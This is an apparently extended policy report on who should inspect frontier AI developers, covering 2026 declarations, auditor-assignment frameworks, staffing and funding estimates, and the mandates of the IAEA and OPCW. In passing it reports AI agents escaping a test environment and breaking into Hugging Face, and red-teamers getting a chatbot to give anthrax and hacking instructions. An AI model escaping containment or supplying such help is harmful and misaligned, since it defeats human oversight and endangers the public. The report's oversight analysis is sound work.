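# Who should inspect frontier AI: the institutional design of an international inspection authority

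## What inspecting frontier AI means and what has been agreed so far

Frontier AI is the usual name for the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time and, by extension, for the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model writes prose, programs computers, answers scientific questions and carries out long tasks with little help, where older AI systems mostly did one job each. The frontier moves with every major release, so nobody can fix a list of frontier developers for long, but any plausible list is short. Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), and one of those, Nvidia, is chiefly a chipmaker. China has its own group, DeepSeek and Alibaba among them. Smaller developers work elsewhere, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, but the United States and China are home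 to most of the field, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

This geography matters for who should inspect these companies because the host state, meaning the country where a developer or data centre is located, can admit or refuse inspectors. For most of these companies, the host state is one of two rivals. If both refused, an authority with a hundred member countries could still have almost nothing to inspect.

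### Inspection, evaluation and audit

In an inspection, an outsider with a recognised mandate checks whether a developer does what a rule or its own commitment requires. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is a structured check of evidence against a stated standard, and it ends in a judgement.

Suppose a company has promised to keep any model that can break into computer networks on machines with no route to the internet. An evaluator gives the model hacking tasks and measures how many it completes, to determine whether the promise applies to that model. An auditor checks network diagrams and access logs against the written containment standard and signs a judgement on whether the company met it. An inspector may do both, or hire people who do, but works under a mandate. This is a treaty, a law or some other recognised commitment that entitles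 the inspector to ask for things the company would rather keep to itself, and to report the findings to somebody other than the company. Without a mandate, an evaluation depends on the company's consent, which the company can withdraw.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, is drafting technical standards for AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools. Such standards can specify what records an agent must leave. Biometric Update points out that governments still have to decide who inspects compliance and what penalties follow.

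### What there is to inspect, and how deep an inspector can look

A developer's governance is perhaps the hardest thing to judge, although it is the easiest to describe. It covers who may decide to train or release a model, which risk assessments they must read first, and whether an engineer can report a problem without losing their job. An inspector learns about this from documents and interviews.

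Security must prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because nobody can take them back once they have leaked. It must also keep the model inside its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of theirs and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Evaluators probe the model itself. They should probably test it together with its surroundings, since the danger from an agent depends on its passwords, tools and network connection as well as its abilities. In work that Biometric Update summarises, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University similarly argues that a risk rating should cover the model as its developer will deploy it and that developers should revisit the rating after updates.

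The fourth object of inspection is the computing site, the data centre where chips train and run models. An inspector there can count the chips and try to establish what they are computing. Of the four, this is the closest to traditional arms control, because it involves equipment at a known address.

How deeply an evaluator can inspect a model depends on the level of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or the intermediate reasoning that the company hides from users. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal workings, including its weights and its activity while it runs, and can retrain it to see how it then behaves. The level of access matters most when a test finds nothing,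 because a black-box evaluator who sees a model fail a dangerous task may have trouble telling whether the model lacks the ability, refuses to show it, or needed better instructions.

### The candidates and three tests for them

An existing international agency could inspect frontier AI. The one named most often is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States could also create a new agency by treaty. Alternatively, an international body could certify each country's regulation of AI companies instead of inspecting the companies itself, which is called jurisdictional certification. A regional body could also inspect, and the obvious candidate is the European Union, which already has an AI Act. National governments could inspect through a regulator or an AI security institute, a government body that tests advanced models,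 such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Private auditors could also do it, once a public or standards body has accredited them as competent and independent.

Any of these must be legitimate, which requires that those whom the inspector binds have consented to its authority, that its procedure is fair, and that people who were not in the room believe its findings. An inspector can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American representative's complaint that the panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The vote shows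 overwhelming consent if we count states, but much less if we count the frontier developers under the consenting states' jurisdiction, and it was consent to a panel that only writes reports. Findings may also not be believed across borders, since China has little reason to accept an American institute's favourable findings about an American company, and the United States has little reason to accept a Chinese institute's about a Chinese one.

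Expertise means people and tools good enough to catch what a developer has missed or would prefer not to disclose. Access means the legal right and the practical ability to reach the evidence. An inspector with expertise can still lack access because the host state can block it. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AISI early access to their models for safety testing, according to CNA. In June, a US government directive had required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A foreign inspector relying on ordinary access to those models would apparently have lost it too.

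### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Governments have so far agreed on no inspector. They have produced two political texts, seven weeks apart, that point towards different ones.

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, alongside the UN General Assembly. Its signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

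Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the Call's wording is more cautious. Members would "explore" an institution that enables verification, which might send its own inspectors or only accredit other people's. Some coverage missed this caution. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes a body that sets binding standards and carries out checks itself. The Call is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

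The Paris Declaration, initiated by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed on 9 November. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent third-party evaluation. The signatories also promise a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation results, and channels for sharing information about incidents, but the declaration creates no new institution.

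| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who would check | Independent evaluators; possibly an international institution that enables verification | National authorities, with independent third-party evaluators |
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission (launch list) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
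| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Notable absences | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India (as of 22 September) | United States, China; Google, Meta |

Sources differ on how many countries signed the Call. The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* also starts from 21 and adds nine that joined shortly afterwards, which would make 30 by late October. The figure of 31 in Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* counts the countries whose leaders attended a follow-up meeting online, not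 signatories. The leaders at that meeting left possible international mechanisms to experts from interested states, and Singapore's prime minister then proposed a pilot scheme for reporting incidents and near misses, modelled on aviation's.

The official copies of the Paris Declaration differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, the organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. It also includes verification among the areas where the signatories need urgent results, while the Canadian copy omits the word. Whatever the reason, the declaration is weak evidence of a consensus on verification in Paris.

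On paper, the Paris text covers more of a company's work than the Call does. The Call's testing requirement applies before deployment, while the Paris developers commit to being able to shut a model down during training and internal use as well. The 2026 breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed happened at this earlier stage, during testing and before any customer had the system, so an inspector who arrived only when a company was ready to release would have missed them.

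The obligation to let evaluators in is weaker, however. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already invites some evaluators can probably carry on as before. The reliance on national authorities is a bigger weakness. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Declaration, but their competent national authority is American, and the American government did not sign. California has binding rules for frontier developers, while the federal process is voluntary. The Declaration therefore adds little to whatever the federal and California governments choose to do about the companies nearest the frontier.

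Critics have attacked both texts for lacking force. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports that Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, had nothing against the content of the Paris text but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. According to cash.ch, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, objects to the Call because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate. In the meantime, he argues, the EU and the US could enforce the laws they have, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison and their companies with fines in the billions. His point about timing is strong, but prosecutors need evidence, and someone must first be able to inspect a developer's test environment to find out what happens inside it.

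### Washington, the scientists and the UN calendar

The American government opposes international inspection. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Donald Trump used his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September to rule out American support for any "globalist scheme" of AI control. On 29 September, he and the six companies signed the White House Accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes its contents as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CNA notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. So Washington accepts outside scrutiny in principle, if it is domestic, private and voluntary. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris Declaration.

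China's representative at the Security Council in September called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative opposed handing responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). It is hard to know how much weight to give the Chinese statement, because China has signed neither the Call nor the Declaration and has yet to say in either forum what an inspector could see in a Chinese data centre.

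About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on 13 October with a narrower proposal for an international body covering AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public. The signatories argue that voluntary commitments are not enough and that, until governments build something more formal, developers should at first keep frontier models under independent oversight on machines cut off from outside networks. CNA reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. His view, which may well be right, hardly counts against the proposal, since containment standards exist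 to prevent engineering failures. The letter is also easier to act on than the Call because it is limited to security. An inspector can check a network against a written rule without anyone first agreeing on when a model is dangerous in general.

Singapore has proposed the most formal route, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the General Assembly for the convention on 26 September, and cited the ITU as a precedent for technical standards and the IAEA as a precedent for verification. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, supports the idea and wants a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration.

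The latest UN vote suggests how difficult those negotiations would be. In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The vote was 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the UN's figure of 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) carries a Russian account that gives 42. China, India and Brazil voted for the draft. The United States and the European Union objected, and CNews attributes the strongest Western resistance to the passages on sharing technology and preventing monopoly. The draft concerns a forum for discussing civilian AI and gives nobody inspection rights. Even so, the EU, whose Commission president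 had signed the Call two months earlier, was on the opposite side from many of the states whose support a UN institution would need.

The United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and Singapore. The declaration is about securing AI supply chains (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026) and has no bearing on inspection.

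The General Assembly takes up the Russian draft in plenary in December. On 15 December 2026 it also holds an informal plenary on responsible AI to build political support before the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. According to Biometric Update, the drafters of any resulting convention would still have to settle whether one jurisdiction must recognise evaluations made in another, and whether the international body would have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments.

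## Which inspection tasks need which inspector, and how many people they take

Governments can split inspection among several bodies. Reading a company's safety policy takes different skills, and exposes different secrets, than trying to get a recipe for a biological weapon out of its newest model. It therefore makes sense to divide the work before choosing the inspectors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this, based on nine industries that already have outside inspectors. It uses "audit" for every kind of outside check, including evaluations.

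### Dividing the work by object and by stage

Stein and colleagues cover security, the model itself, and governance, in which they include how a company handles its training data. They do not cover the fourth object of inspection, computing sites. An audit of the model can use benchmarks (standard sets of questions), adversarial tests (in which experts try to make the model do something dangerous), or studies of the model's effects on users and society.

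Each audit has three stages. The first is developing the audit, which means writing the rules and building the tests. The second is collecting the evidence, and the third is judging it and writing the report. For a benchmark, these stages are choosing the questions, running the model on them, and deciding whether the score warrants more tests or changes to the model. Different people can do each stage. For example, a company could run a test that a regulator wrote and send the regulator the scores to judge.

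Four kinds of auditor could take on any stage: a public body, a private auditor the public body appoints, a private auditor the company chooses and pays, and the company's own staff. A public body can demand evidence and hold security clearances, but it hires slowly. Private firms can grow faster, but those hoping for repeat business from the company have a reason to be lenient. The company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

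### What nine industries suggest

The right kind of auditor for a task depends mainly on what Stein and colleagues call the task's criticality. Criticality has four components, which they could not observe directly, so they used a proxy for each.

| Factor | Meaning | Substitute measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk uncertainty | How poorly people understand the risk and how to measure it | Length of the relevant international (ISO) standards, and the share of standards still in draft |
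| Harm to outsiders | How badly an accident could hurt third parties, and how likely it is | The most relevant event in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Verification cost | How hard it is to check a company's claims | How invasive the test is, from a desk check up to experiments in real use |
| Sensitivity of information | The damage if somebody misuses what the auditor learns | The strictest government secrecy rule that applies |

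They also recorded how concentrated each market is, how rare its auditors' skills are (judged by salaries) and how much public attention it gets (judged by Google News results). They scored every factor 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) and averaged the scores for each industry.

Three of the nine cases are cybersecurity checks, at nuclear plants, military contractors and power grids. The others are the certification of civil aircraft, the approval of medical software, the authorisation of radio devices, the audit of public companies' accounts, the monitoring of credit ratings, and the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Nuclear cybersecurity has the highest average (2.66), followed by aviation (2.43) and medical software (2.29). In all three, public bodies take part in developing, collecting and judging. Credit ratings (1.5), accounting and radio devices (both 1.43) have the lowest averages.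 In these cases, the public body mostly helps to write the rules, and private parties do the rest.

The average score for advanced AI is between 1.7 and 2.86. The lower figure is close to the score for credit ratings and the higher one is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity, so a government cannot decide what to do from the scoring alone. Anyone who thinks the risks of frontier AI are modest can use the same method to justify a mostly private system.

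Some of the scores are also questionable. Stein and colleagues scored the harm from medical software as high and the harm from online platforms as low, although the risk-register events for both have limited impact and a 1 to 5% likelihood. The event for medical software is an accident with dangerous goods, and the one for platforms is public disorder. Changing the medical score to low would bring that industry's average down from 2.29 to 2, level with the platforms. This would not overturn the general pattern, but with only nine cases a few such judgements could matter. AI scored low on sensitivity in 2024 because few laws then restricted the sharing of information about models, so that score reflects the law rather than the danger. Stein and colleagues accept that the true score could be high.

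The comparison has larger limits as evidence. Eight of the nine regimes are American, although a brief look at their EU and British counterparts showed no major differences. Each of the nine operates within a single jurisdiction. Most importantly, Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any regime works. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing where criticality is high, and they assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that oversight works best when the overseer's strengths match the conditions. If that assumption is wrong, the pattern might reflect little more than each regulator's history.

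### The three-step logic

Stein and colleagues use these cases to derive three steps for assigning an audit. The first is to ask whether the audit is critical. If it is, independence takes priority, and only a public body or an auditor it appoints should carry out the audit. They would let the company choose its auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.

The next step is to ask who could do the audits efficiently, because they already have the staff, skills and access or could acquire them quickly. A large volume of audits favours private firms. Radio devices, for example, are too numerous and varied for a public body to check each one. Having few models and developers makes it more feasible for a public body to do the audits itself. In the last step, the government picks the kind of auditor whose strengths fit the answers from the earlier steps.

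For frontier AI, this means that public bodies and the experts they appoint would run the tests for critical risks that need grey-box or white-box access or reveal sensitive information. Under public oversight, accredited private auditors can collect the evidence on governance and most security matters and run standard benchmarks. Everyone, including the developers, can help create the audits, because the field is young and the companies hold much of the knowledge.

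The choice of inspector should probably depend more on how dangerous the result is than on how deep the access goes. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), four specialists at Britain's AISI ask a chatbot for help making anthrax. It refuses, but after they send it thousands of automated prompts, it produces a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. Sending prompts requires only black-box access, yet no government would want the output in a private auditor's files without strict controls.

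### Two tasks run through the logic

An accredited private firm could review a developer's safety policy, with a public body checking the firm's work. The auditor reads the company's commitments on testing, security and shutdown, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether the company has kept them. A few people can do this in a few weeks. A private firm could do the job because most of the information is not dangerous and other industries have plenty of compliance auditors with transferable skills.

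That answer seems too easy for one part of the policy. A safety policy usually sets a level of ability at which the company must add protections or stop. An ordinary auditor can check whether the company respected that level, but deciding whether the company set it in the right place is much harder because the underlying risk is so uncertain. Dividing the task by stage helps. The public body decides what levels are acceptable, the private auditor collects the evidence, and the public body judges any case close to those levels.

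In a white-box test for weapons-related capability, evaluators work with the full model, perhaps retraining it to remove its refusals, to learn whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. All four factors favor a public body for this task: the potential harm is extreme, there is no settled test, the work takes a large team, and both the model and the results are sensitive. For such tasks, Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior people from the company, with security clearances for those who need them.

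However, their reasoning covers only the choice between public and private inspectors, and an international authority also has to choose between one public body and another. Security clearances are national, and the reasons for keeping a weapons test out of private hands are also reasons for a host state to keep it out of foreign hands. The task where independence matters most is therefore likely to be the one that host states guard most closely. A host state has much less to protect in the policy review, so an outside reviewer should meet less resistance there.

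### What existing bodies have to work with

An inspectorate's expertise depends partly on how many inspectors it has, and the best-known inspectorates are small. The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 2023, Nuclear Engineering International gives a similar number of checks and over 14,000 days at sites, which is under five days per check and about 40 days in the field per inspector. Nuclear inspectors can work this quickly because they mostly repeat established procedures. A month-long test of one AI model by ten people would take about 200 person-days.

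The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's Uppsala University study of arms control inspections, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Its 2026 budget allocates €33.2 million of €82.9 million to verification (OPCW, 2025).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to a working inspectorate for frontier AI, although it has no regulatory power. It reports having more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, and the government promised another £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

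Its American counterpart, CAISI, has about an eighth of the British budget, although the United States hosts most frontier developers. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year. CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), hired and fired a director within days in April. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in as director since. In October, the White House also planned to take over three of the center's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

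| Body | Staff | Money | Pay and tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 2,500, of whom 350 are inspectors (heise online) | €384 million (heise online) | Inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) |
| OPCW | About 100 inspectors (Andersson Sundén and colleagues) | €82.9 million for 2026 (OPCW) | About $105,000 for a mid-level inspector; seven-year limit |
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff (AI Security Institute) | About £66 million a year (Mint) | Up to £145,000 below senior leaders (The New York Times) |
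| CAISI | $10 million would pay about 50 people at AISI's top rate | $10 million a year (Associated Press) | No permanent director |

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's 2024 recruitment drive for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a useful guide to the scale of such work. Stein and colleagues report that the Commission sought 40 specialists and 10 assistants, and estimate that only about a fifth of the posts were technical. A team with that mix could supervise private auditors, but it would struggle to run white-box tests.

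### How many people an inspectorate would need

Stein and colleagues asked eleven specialists how many people each audit task takes for one new model or major update. Three worked at AI companies, three at regulators, two at universities and three at non-profits. For the near future, assuming the risks prove high, they estimated with 80% confidence that expert adversarial testing would take 10 to 100 people for a month, as would white-box testing. Penetration tests and other security checks would take two to five people for a month.

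These ranges make a rough estimate possible for an inspectorate that follows the division of work above. It rests on the following assumptions.

- There are six developers in the low case, the number that Stein and colleagues assume when they measure market concentration. The high case has twelve, to take in more Chinese and smaller developers.
- Each developer produces two models or major updates a year in the low case and four in the high case. Minor updates get no full inspection.
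- The inspectorate runs the adversarial and white-box tests itself. The low case takes the bottom of the specialists' range, ten people for a month on each. The high case has a dozen people on each of three threats (hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and escape from human control), because Stein and colleagues expect a single threat to need up to a dozen.
- Private auditors run the benchmarks and collect the evidence on governance, training data and security. The inspectorate judges what they collect. For all these smaller tasks, the low and high cases take the two ends of the specialists' ranges.
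- A month is four working weeks, and an inspector works 44 weeks a year.
- Each developer has resident inspectors all year, two in the low case and five in the high case, since the 2026 breaches happened before release.
- For every inspector there is one other employee. Half of these build new tests, and half handle management, law, security and computing.
- Data-centre inspections and studies of AI's effects on users and society are extra.

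| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Models a year | 12 | 48 |
| Person-weeks per model: expert adversarial tests | 40 | 144 |
| White-box tests | 40 | 144 |
| Reading technical documentation | 4 | 8 |
| Judging the evidence from model tests | 12 | 80 |
| Judging the private auditors' evidence | 6 | 16 |
| Managing the inspection | 8 | 20 |
| **Total person-weeks per model** | **110** | **412** |
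| Inspectors for model work | 30 | 449 |
| Resident inspectors | 12 | 60 |
| Other staff | 42 | 509 |
| **Total staff** | **84** | **1,018** |

Inspections would therefore take between about 85 and 1,000 people. Even the high case assumes fewer people on the two large tests than the top of the specialists' ranges. With 100 people on each, the total would exceed 2,000. Three-quarters of the staff would be technical, in line with the 70 to 90% at the American regulators of aircraft and medical devices.

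AISI's experience suggests that the low case is not absurd. With about 100 technical staff, it has tested models from several companies and found serious gaps in every one. According to The New York Times, one AISI team took about six hours to get a new OpenAI model to give hacking tips despite its safeguards. But showing that a safeguard fails is quicker than showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because one successful attempt is enough. Evaluators who find no dangerous ability have to keep trying until they are reasonably sure they have not missed it.

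Stein and colleagues use a different method and also estimate that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of staff. They took the number of people who do audit work at each American regulator and scaled it by revenue to the size of the US generative AI industry, then $25 billion. By this method, AI would need 600 to 900 people if it resembled aviation, 100 to 200 if it resembled medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 if it resembled nuclear cybersecurity. The agreement with the estimate above is mildly reassuring, but revenue is a poor guide to the workload. If developers doubled their sales without releasing any more models, the staffing estimate would double too, and Stein and colleagues concede that the demand for audits may not follow industry size.

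Most of the gap between the low and high cases comes, in roughly equal parts, from the number of models to inspect and the effort spent on each. The authority can partly control the number of models, because its rules will define what counts as a major update. If the definition is too loose, companies can avoid inspection by releasing in small steps, but if it is too strict, inspectors will spend their time on models that hardly differ from the previous ones.

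Using private auditors to run the benchmarks and collect the evidence on governance, training data and security would save the inspectorate 27 person-weeks per model in the low case and 104 in the high case, only about a fifth of the total work. Private auditors may still be worth using for other reasons, such as speed or specialist knowledge, but most of the work is in the tests that Stein and colleagues would reserve for public inspectors.

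A permanent staff large enough for the busiest month would be idle in others. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private organisations, with contracts agreed in advance so that the public body can call on them quickly. Non-profit evaluators such as METR would be natural members. The pool would be less useful to an international inspectorate if each host state insisted on clearing every expert separately.

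### Competing for staff

People who could do this work can earn more elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put pay at $500,000 to $3 million a year for senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies, and at $80,000 to $130,000 for IAEA and OPCW inspectors. They give no source for these figures, but other evidence is broadly consistent. OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-3)* offers about $8,700 a month, or roughly $105,000 a year. Its *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* advertises the organisation's top verification post at about $191,000, slightly less than the £145,000 (about $195,000) that AISI can pay a specialist below its senior leaders.

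AISI has nevertheless filled its posts. According to The New York Times, many of its staff left multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". An international inspectorate might attract people with the same public spirit, but it would have to offer comparable work. AISI's researchers test models before almost anyone else. In April AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. If an inspectorate has weak access to models, good engineers will have little reason to join it, and its expertise will suffer. It is also unclear whether an inspectorate could recruit 500 people worldwide the way AISI recruited about 100 in London.

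Higher pay would help and would not be enormously expensive. If the inspectorate paid its technical staff $500,000 each and everyone else AISI's top rate, its payroll would be about $36 million in the low case and $430 million in the high case, excluding computers, offices and travel. The high figure is close to the IAEA's entire budget. The politics may be harder, since member states would have to accept inspectors earning several times as much as their own senior diplomats.

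Tenure rules can make recruitment harder. The OPCW hires inspectors on two-year contracts, and professional staff may serve no more than seven years in total. Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a brain drain and advise an AI inspectorate to learn from it. In a steady state, a seven-year limit would force the high-case inspectorate to replace at least 73 of its 509 inspectors every year.

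Turnover has some value in a field where, the same researchers estimate, capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An engineer who left a frontier company six years ago may know little about how frontier companies train models now. But a fixed limit also removes inspectors whose knowledge is current, and every inspector knows in advance when they will need another job. A chemist leaving the OPCW can look for work across a huge chemical industry, while an AI inspector's most likely employers are the dozen companies they have been inspecting. Stein and colleagues list the hope of such a job among the threats to a public body's independence. Renewable contracts without a limit, with regular training or secondments required, would probably be better for AI inspectors.

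Movement from companies to the inspectorate is harder to avoid, because the companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so selling probably cost him a lot of money. An inspectorate needs a rule that inspectors sell such stakes, since nobody would trust findings from an inspector who owned shares in the company or its rival. It should expect the rule to put off some of the best candidates.

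A ban on working for inspected companies after leaving would also make recruitment harder. If it covered the whole industry for two years, few engineers would apply. A narrower ban could cover only the companies a person had inspected, but it would leave jobs open only if the inspectorate assigned each inspector to two or three developers instead of rotating them through all of them. Inspectors would then be less able to compare companies, but that is perhaps a smaller loss than having few applicants.

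### Who pays

Assessed contributions from member states cover €80 million of the OPCW's €82.9 million budget for 2026, and 32 states were in arrears when the OPCW adopted it. The OPCW approved 210 inspections of chemical industry sites for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW pointed out that 241 a year was normal before the pandemic and asked for a return to that number. The delegation also praised the OPCW for keeping its budget within zero nominal growth, which means that inflation reduces the budget's real value every year.

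The IAEA's regular budget covers inspections, but improvements to its methods and equipment depend heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). This weakness is tolerable for nuclear material because last year's methods still work. It would be a serious mistake to fund AI inspection the same way, because an inspectorate that relied on donors to pay for new tests would soon be running outdated tests that revealed little. Its regular budget would have to cover test development as well.

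National funding both arrives and disappears more quickly. Britain has repeatedly increased AISI's funding, while CAISI's depends on Congress and an administration that has changed its leadership twice this year. In June the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). That legal basis would at least make CAISI harder to abolish quietly.

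A levy on developers would make those who create the need for inspection pay for it. Split equally, the payroll above comes to about $6 million per developer in the low case and $36 million in the high case, which companies that pay individual engineers up to $3 million can afford. There is a precedent in American accounting, where the Securities and Exchange Commission approves both the budget of the body that oversees auditors and the fee that funds it. Importantly, the companies have no say over who inspects them or how much the inspector receives.

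A levy is unreliable, however, when so few developers pay it. If one of six developers withheld its share, the inspectorate would lose a sixth of its income, and the same could happen if a developer moved or merged. An international body also has no power to tax companies, so host states would have to collect the money and pass it on. The United States could then withhold the levy as easily as it could withhold its own contribution.

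Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public budget and industry fees. States should probably fund the permanent staff and test development, which the inspectorate needs however many models appear, while developers pay a fixed fee for each model that needs inspection, so that income rises with the workload. Developers should pay the fee before the inspection starts, and it should be the same whatever the inspectors find.

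## Giving the job to an existing international agency

Using an existing agency could save some of the years it would take to build an inspectorate of several hundred people. The IAEA already sends inspectors into nuclear sites around the world, and the OPCW sends them into chemical plants. Both have the legal privileges and procedures that a new authority would have to negotiate, but neither has a general right to inspect AI.

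### What the two treaties allow

Article III of the IAEA's 1956 Statute lets the agency apply safeguards to nuclear materials, equipment and information that it has supplied itself. It can also apply them to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" if the parties ask, and to any of a state's activities "in the field of atomic energy" if that state asks. The agency probably could not check an AI agreement between two countries, even at their request, because its objectives in Article II concern only atomic energy. The opposing argument is that the words "in the field of atomic energy" limit only a state's own activities, and not arrangements between states. If a reactor powered a data centre, an IAEA inspector could at most count the fuel in the reactor, and could not inspect the data centre's chips.

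The IAEA's Statute does not by itself oblige every member to admit inspectors. For most countries, that obligation comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. Under voluntary agreements, they choose which civilian facilities the agency may visit. Even for nuclear material, then, the IAEA inspects largely by invitation in the two countries where most frontier AI developers work.

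The OPCW's founding treaty, the *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), binds the great powers on the same terms as other member states. Article VI allows routine inspections of chemicals on three lists, related facilities, and some other chemical plants. These inspections cannot cover AI models because they are not chemicals.

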